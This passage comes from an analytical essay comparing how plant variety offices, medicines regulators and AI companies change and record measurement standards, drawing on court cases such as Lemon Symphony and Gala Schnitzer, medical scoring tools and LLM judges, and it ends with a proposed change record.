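Pierson and colleagues could not identify the features in the X-rays that explained their network's predictions, and later work gave a reason for caution. In *The Risk of Shortcutting in Deep Learning Algorithms for Medical Imaging Research*, Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) trained networks on knee X-rays from the same research programme to predict whether patients avoided beer or refried beans. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the networks scored 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans. A knee does not show whether a patient avoids beer or beans, so the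 networks must have used other information, such as signs of the patient's background or of the clinic that took the image.

A pain score could use the same kind of shortcut. If a network can partly infer a patient's race from an X-ray, and Black patients in the training data report more pain, it can predict more pain for them without detecting any damage. Adjusting for its score would shrink the racial gap in pain for the wrong reason. One check is to test whether the score predicts pain among Black patients alone, and among patients at the same clinic. A better check would be to find the physical feature behind the score and confirm it by another method, such as an MRI.

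Even a score that passed these checks would justify only some changes to the standard. It would show that the old grade misses some painful damage, so doctors should not treat a low grade as proof that a patient's pain comes from elsewhere. But passing wouldn't establish that the network measures severity better in every sense. A surgeon may also need to know how much cartilage is left or how quickly the joint is deteriorating, and a network trained to predict one of those might rank the same knees differently.

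Predicting pain also does not show who will benefit from treatment. Pierson and colleagues suggest that their score could give more Black patients access to knee replacement, since doctors use severity to decide whom to refer. But patients with high scores might benefit more or less from surgery than patients with high grades from radiologists. To find out, researchers would need to follow patients whom the two measures classify differently, and compare pain in those who had surgery with pain in similar patients who did not.

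## Who may change the standard, and how is the change recorded?

An institution with good evidence for a new measurement still has to decide whether to adopt it. A network may predict knee pain better than radiologists' grades do, but somebody has to decide whether "severe" should refer to pain, lost cartilage or the need for surgery.

Plant offices, medicines regulators and AI companies make such decisions in very different ways. The table compares them on four questions.

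| | Plant varieties | Clinical scoring tools | LLM judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves a change? | UPOV's committees for the common guidelines, and each office for its own | The regulator, for a stated use | Whoever runs the evaluation |
| Who is heard? | Government experts and breeders' organisations | Mainly the tool's developer | Nobody has to be |
| What evidence is required? | A complete draft that the experts accept | A validation study | None |
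| What happens to earlier decisions? | Rights normally stand, but an office can rewrite a variety's description | Finished trials keep their results unless someone rescores them | Old scores stay in circulation unless someone rescores them |

### How UPOV amends a characteristic

UPOV's *Development of Test Guidelines* (2025) describes how the union writes or fully revises the guideline for a species:

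1. The Technical Committee commissions the work and assigns it to a working party of government-appointed experts.
2. A leading expert drafts the text with other interested experts. Breeders' organisations attend the working party's meetings as observers.
3. An editorial committee checks the draft against UPOV's drafting rules and compares the translations. It does not review the technical content.
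4. The Technical Committee adopts the draft at a meeting or by correspondence. By correspondence, the draft counts as adopted if nobody comments within six weeks, and any comment sends it back to the working party.

Smaller changes can follow a shorter procedure. If plant breeding produces a new flower colour, for example, any member or observer organisation can propose a partial revision directly to the working party. UPOV's office can correct an obvious editorial mistake on its own and report it to the committee afterwards. The document's reference shows the kind of change. A full revision turns TG/500/1 into TG/500/2, while a partial revision adds "Rev." and a correction adds "Corr."

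Measuring a bean pod along its middle line would fit the procedure for a partial revision, but an office could make the change without starting one. UPOV accepts that an office may need to modify a characteristic in its own national guideline. It asks the office to report the change, and in the meantime the office may mention the difference in its test reports. UPOV's guidelines are recommendations, and only its Convention binds the members.

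The guideline may not show the change. It marks each characteristic with a code that begins with V if examiners judge it by eye and M if they measure it. If software replaced an examiner's visual judgement of an onion's shape, the code should change from V to M. But a ruler and a camera both measure pod length, so its code would remain M even if switching to a camera changed the definition of length.

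A complete draft guideline has to explain its characteristics and name example varieties that illustrate the notes. These varieties could serve as an anchor set. If the guideline names one bean variety as an example of note 5 for pod length and new software gives it note 7, the office knows that notes are being assigned differently. However, the revision steps do not include counting how many existing varieties would get a different note. The experts may well consider this, but they can adopt a new definition without a table showing which varieties would be reclassified.

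Guidance on methods such as COYU is in a separate document, which UPOV's Council adopts. According to UPOV, the working party on testing methods agreed in June 2026 that the description of how to calculate COYU could be made clearer "at a later stage". Practice was already ahead of the common text, since British offices were running the old and new versions in parallel.

The European Union's Community Plant Variety Office (CPVO) grants rights valid in all member states. Under *Article 22 Decision on test guidelines* (2016), part of the office's procedural rules, its Administrative Council adopts test guidelines proposed by its President and publishes the date of each decision. The President may issue a provisional guideline in the meantime. If the Council later adopts something different, examinations that have already begun continue unaffected unless the Council decides otherwise. This protects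 breeders from a change of rules halfway through a trial.

### Lemon Symphony: the same daisy, three notes apart

Two long European disputes show how these powers work when a competitor objects. Both concerned a change in what examiners compared, though neither was about software.

Lemon Symphony is a South African daisy. The German plant office examined it for the CPVO in 1997 and described its shoots as "erect" (note 1). The CPVO granted its breeder, Jørn Hansson, a plant variety right in 1999. Two years later another breeder, Ralf Schräder, applied for a right in a daisy called Sumost 01. Hansson objected that it was too similar to Lemon Symphony, and sued a company that was selling it.

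BDK Advokati's *Plant Variety Rights*, a law firm's account of the case, reports that an expert report of 2003 described Lemon Symphony's shoots as semi-erect. In 2007 the CPVO changed the official description from "erect" to "semi-erect to horizontal" (note 4). The old and new descriptions of Lemon Symphony are three notes apart, a difference that would normally make two varieties in the same trial distinct.

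Schräder offered two explanations. If the plant had changed over the years, it was not stable, and Hansson should lose his right. Alternatively, the plants examined in 1997 had been trimmed and treated with growth regulators, so the original description had never fitted the variety. The CPVO instead attributed the difference to a change in the scale. UPOV had issued a new guideline for these daisies in 2000, and examiners had more varieties to compare. A plant can look erect beside a few sprawling varieties but only semi-erect once breeders produce more upright ones.

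The CPVO also compared photographs from 1997, 2003 and 2004 and found no substantial change, according to Fieldfisher's *Ralf Schräder v Community Plant Variety Office (CPVO)*. This comparison is like rescoring stored cases. If the plants looked alike in all three years, the photographs count against both of Schräder's explanations, because treated plants in 1997 should have looked different from untreated plants in the later years.

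In September 2012 the EU's General Court upheld the refusal to annul Hansson's right. It found that Lemon Symphony would have been distinct in 1997 even if examiners had called its shoots semi-erect, and that Schräder had no evidence that the growth regulators had a lasting effect. On appeal, the Court of Justice reached the same result in 2015 (C-546/12 P). According to Fieldfisher, the Court of Justice accepted that an office may need to adapt a classification as guidelines develop and new varieties appear. It also held that the CPVO has to reinvestigate a granted right only if the challenger's evidence raises serious doubts.

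An office can therefore update a description without taking away the right, provided the plant is the same. The ruling makes sense, but it leaves old descriptions unreliable for comparison. An examiner who compared a new daisy at note 4 with Lemon Symphony's old note 1 might have called them distinct without growing them together. Schräder's daisy, Sumost 01, did not benefit from this mistake, because a further examination still found it not clearly distinct, according to the legal blog IPKat (2012).

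The dispute also exposed a gap in who must be consulted about a change. UPOV's *Variety Descriptions*, a presentation by the CPVO, quotes the law that lets the office adapt a description on its own initiative "upon consultation with the holder". The law gives competitors no similar role, although they use the description to work out what is protected. IE-Forum's *Nietigverklaring van de aanpassing van de beschrijving van het plantenras* (2013) records Schräder's argument that the change affected him directly and individually. The General Court did not decide whether it did. It set aside the CPVO Board of Appeal's decision on the new description, along with two other decisions, because the Board had not properly summoned him to the hearing.

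### Gala Schnitzer: a difference that was not on the list

The breeder of the Gala Schnitzer apple applied for protection in January 1999. The German office grew it beside Baigent, the most similar known variety. In December 2005 the office reported that Gala Schnitzer was distinct because of its broad stripes, which got note 7 compared with Baigent's note 4.

Stripe width was in neither the guideline in force when the examination of Gala Schnitzer began nor the one the CPVO adopted in 2003. UPOV added it to its apple guideline in April 2005. The CPVO's President authorised its use for that variety in December 2006, a year after the final report, and the CPVO granted the right two months later. The owner and the licensee of the rights in Baigent objected.

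IPPT's *Schniga v CPVO* (2017) reproduces the Court of Justice's judgment in case C-625/15 P. The Court held that the President of the Community Plant Variety Office (CPVO) could add a characteristic to those listed for an examination, even after the examination had ended, as long as examiners had found it during the examination. A plant may differ in a way that nobody expected when the test began. The owners of the Baigent variety could not insist that examiners look only at the listed characteristics.

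The second was the evidence. The protocol required observations from two growing seasons, but when the CPVO granted the right, its report on stripe width covered only 2005. The Court held that the office's wide discretion did not allow it to ignore its own technical rules. But more than 18 years after the apple's application was filed, the Court also annulled the Board of Appeal's decisions to reject it, because the Board should first have sent the case back for the office to complete the examination.

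The two-season rule matters most when an office chooses a characteristic after seeing the plants. Suppose an examiner checks 40 unlisted features of two varieties that are really the same, and each feature independently has a 1% chance of appearing different in a given season. The chance of at least one false difference is 33%. If the same feature must differ again in a second season, the chance falls to about 0.4%. This safeguard is more important when software can measure hundreds of features.

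The judgment gives an office more freedom to add a measurement than to lower the standard of proof for it. The judgment does not directly cover redefining a listed feature, such as pod length, but by the same reasoning an office would have to show that the newly measured difference is repeatable.

It also leaves the choice with the office. The German examiners had first proposed a different unlisted feature, the colour at the base of the flower's filaments. Experts had considered it for UPOV's new guideline but dropped it to keep the list short. The office's recorded reason for calling a variety new can also differ from the breeder's. In a later case about an onion, the breeder had named low levels of two chemical properties as its distinguishing features. Cuatrecasas' *The official variety description suffices to demonstrate the distinctness of the variety* (2024) indicates that the General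 Court found the official description enough.

### When a machine counts as an analyst

The International Seed Testing Association (ISTA) sets the rules laboratories follow to test batches of seed, for example for purity. It has dealt with automation more directly than UPOV has. ISTA's *Introducing New Technologies Equivalent to the Human Analyst for Seed Analysis* (2024) starts from the idea that some machines do the same job as a human analyst's eyes.

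If a machine is equivalent to an analyst in this sense, the laboratory only has to verify that the machine is competent to perform the test method, and does not have to validate the method again. A fully automated system must work under supervision and meet the same requirements as a human analyst. A machine that only helps an analyst see may not need a separate check, unless it effectively decides the result.

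A laboratory using a machine that needs training must document the training and then enter the machine in proficiency tests, in which laboratories examine the same samples and compare results. It must also keep monitoring the machine, record which species the machine can handle, and be able to trace every result to the equipment that produced it. ISTA's auditors can inspect all the data.

These requirements are useful, and most would suit an LLM judge, but it is hard to decide what counts as equivalent. ISTA tells anyone proposing a new technology to discuss this with the technical committee responsible for the test, but its policy contains no numerical limit on disagreement. A machine could do as well as a good analyst on a proficiency test and still reject slightly more seed of one species every time.

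The policy also does not mention software updates. The monitoring programme should detect a large shift after an update, but a laboratory could reasonably repeat the verification before using the new version for certificates.

### Approval for one use and one version

Medicines regulators approve a tool for a particular "context of use", which specifies what the tool may help to decide and under what conditions. The European Medicines Agency, for example, accepted AIM-MASH, the program that scores liver biopsies, only for certain drug trials.

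The acceptance also covers only a locked version of the program, which the developer has frozen so that it cannot keep learning from new slides. If PathAI retrained the program and it became better at recognising stage 1 fibrosis, the existing acceptance would still not cover the new version.

This rule is easy to apply because anyone can check a version number. But it tracks when the software changes, not when the boundary moves. A new version might fix a display error without changing any patient's stage, and a laboratory might change its stain and shift many stages while the software stays the same. Regulators therefore need both version control and regular checks on stored biopsies.

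The US procedure for medical devices is more flexible. Since a 2022 change in the law, a manufacturer can ask the Food and Drug Administration to approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The plan describes the intended modifications and how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. Once the plan is approved, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. A change outside the plan needs a new review if it could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. These plans are for devices, so they do not apply to AIM-MASH in its role as a qualified tool for drug trials.

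Moving a category boundary calls for review only if it changes the device's intended use or could significantly affect its performance, and even then the plan's own limits may permit it. Suppose a screening program's plan requires each new version to detect at least 85% of people with a disease and to clear at least 85% of those without it. The program screens 1,000 people, 200 of whom have the disease.

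| | Old version | New version |
|---|---:|---:|
| People with the disease whom it flags | 172 of 200 (86%) | 190 of 200 (95%) |
| People without the disease whom it clears | 760 of 800 (95%) | 688 of 800 (86%) |
| Total flagged | 212 | 302 |

Both versions meet the limits, but the new one flags 42% more people. It correctly flags 18 more who are ill and wrongly flags 72 more who are not. That may be worthwhile if the disease is dangerous and the follow-up test is cheap, but it changes what a positive result means. A plan could prevent an unnoticed shift by also limiting how many people may change category in each direction.

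Patients whose category changes have little part in this. The developer submits the evidence and answers the regulator's questions. A patient whose biopsy falls just short of stage 2 may never learn that another version would have let them into the trial.

### Nobody has to approve an LLM judge

No outside body has authority over what counts as a helpful answer. A company can rewrite its rubric or replace its judge without permission, and no general rule requires it to announce the change. The organisers of a particular test have some control. For example, the US standards institute NIST decides how to grade the systems entered in its own search competition. NIST has also drafted guidance on automated benchmark evaluations of language models, but companies don't have to follow it.

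Researchers have proposed rules of their own. Dietz draws on guidelines for LLM judges that she and colleagues published in 2025, and lists four conditions for trusting a judge:

- The judge is independent of the system it grades. They should not share a model family, prompts or training signals.
- The judge answers narrow questions that people can inspect, instead of giving one overall impression.
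- The evaluation relies on material from people that a language model could not guess, such as a list of facts a good answer must contain.
- People check the judge again in every round of evaluation, using current systems.

The first condition is the hardest to keep, because developers increasingly build similar judges into their systems. Dietz therefore regards a judge's scores as valid only for the datasets, human judgements and kind of system used to check it, and treats any wider use as extrapolation. This limit closely resembles a regulator's context of use, except that nobody can withdraw approval from a company that goes beyond it.

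Dietz's conditions address whether a judge is accurate now but do less to keep scores comparable over time. A team could replace its judge every year, meet all four conditions each time, and still not know whether its product had improved.

The main public record of a company's evaluations is often the system card, a report that accompanies a new model. OpenAI's card for GPT-5, published in August 2025, warns that its figures for older models come from the latest versions of those models and may differ slightly from the figures published at launch. This helps readers understand which models are being compared, but it doesn't let them separate a change in the model from a change in the grader.

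To compare a new model with an older one after changing the grader, the company has to score the older model's stored answers with the new grader. Suppose an old model scored 82 when it was released, and the company then adopts a stricter grader, which gives a new model 80. If the new grader gives the old model's stored answers 76, the new model has improved by four points, even though its score is lower than the original 82. A system card could print all three figures in one row. Printing only 76 and 80 would make a fair comparison, but readers who remembered the 82 would not know why it had changed.

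Companies have some good reasons not to publish everything. If a rubric for dangerous requests became public, people could use it to find answers that the judge would miss. But a company can announce that it changed the grader and how much the scores moved without releasing the rubric.

### Is formal approval worth the delay?

The best argument against formal control is that it keeps known errors in use. Statisticians reported the bias in COYU in 2008, and offices were still replacing the old calculation in 2026. *UPOV Updates* (2024), from the plant breeders' association CIOPORA, describes a grapevine guideline that had been under discussion for six years. Most of the changes in the last round were editorial. If an AI company took six years to correct its judge, the models being graded and the products the criteria were written for would be out of use before the correction was made.

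Delay can also hurt the people the procedure is meant to protect. If a clinical program misses disease in one group of patients, it will keep missing cases while a committee considers the change.

Yet the approval procedure caused only part of the delay in these examples. UPOV can adopt an uncontroversial draft by correspondence in six weeks, and CIOPORA's report lists guidelines for weigela and amaryllis that were going through this process in 2024. In the Gala Schnitzer case, some of the delay arose because the CPVO granted the right without waiting for a second season's observations of stripe width, and the Court found the examination improper on that ground.

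The case for notice is stronger than the case for prior approval. A breeder who knows that an office will measure pods along the middle line can choose which trait to rely on. If a patient knows that her clinic has changed its software, she will not mistake a new category for a change in her body. Giving notice takes little effort and need not delay the correction.

A right to contest the result is more useful if people can also contest the measurement. The European courts gave limited help with this in the Lemon Symphony case, where the General Court reviewed the technical findings only for obvious errors and Schräder succeeded only on procedural points. An affected person therefore needs a review by someone with technical knowledge before the case reaches a court. That reviewer needs the original image or answer, the results from both methods, and the power to change the decision.

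The approval a change needs should depend on how many results it alters and how hard the decisions are to reverse. A developer who uses an automated judge to compare two drafts of a product can change the judge freely and keep a note. If the judge's scores are public, the company should announce the change and rescore old answers. If the change decides who gets a legal right or a treatment, someone who did not build the tool should approve it. In an urgent case, the institution could use the corrected method at once, report results from both the old and corrected methods, and let the approving body decide afterwards whether to keep the change.

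This would require AI companies to do more than they have to now. It would sometimes require less of plant offices, because they would not need to discuss a correction for years once a comparison had shown that it moves no variety across a boundary.

### What a change record needs

A minimal record can fit on one page. The example below is for a fictional plant office that starts measuring bean pods with a camera.

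| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Written standard | "Clearly distinguishable", unchanged |
| Old criterion | Straight-line distance between the ends of the pod |
| New criterion | Length along the middle of the pod, without the stem |
| Instrument | Camera, lighting, software version and the range of lengths for each note |
| Reason | Length should not depend on how far the pod bends |
| Comparison | 200 varieties measured both ways: 186 keep their note, 14 move up and none moves down |
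| Cases most affected | All 14 have strongly bent pods |
| Approval and start date | Name of the deciding body, who was consulted, and the first season |
| Earlier decisions | Existing rights stand, the office remeasures the 14 varieties, and current trials finish with the ruler |
| Review | A breeder can ask for both measurements and an examiner's decision |
| Stored material | Original photographs and the old software |

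Existing procedures leave out the comparison more often than any other entry. It should state how many varieties moved up and how many moved down, since 14 moving up has different consequences from seven moving each way. If the office had reported only that 93% of notes stayed the same, nobody would have known that the change affected just one kind of bean.

For an LLM judge, the instrument includes the exact model version, the prompt, the settings and the code that turns the judge's reply into a score. The company should also store the judge's raw replies and the old scores, in case the provider withdraws the model.

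Each result also has to show which version of the criterion produced it. When the German office corrected its report on Gala Schnitzer, it stated that examiners had tested the apple under UPOV's 1995 guideline but had written its description using the CPVO's 2003 table, so that later varieties could be compared with it. An examiner who opened that file years later would know which of the apple's notes could be compared with new ones.
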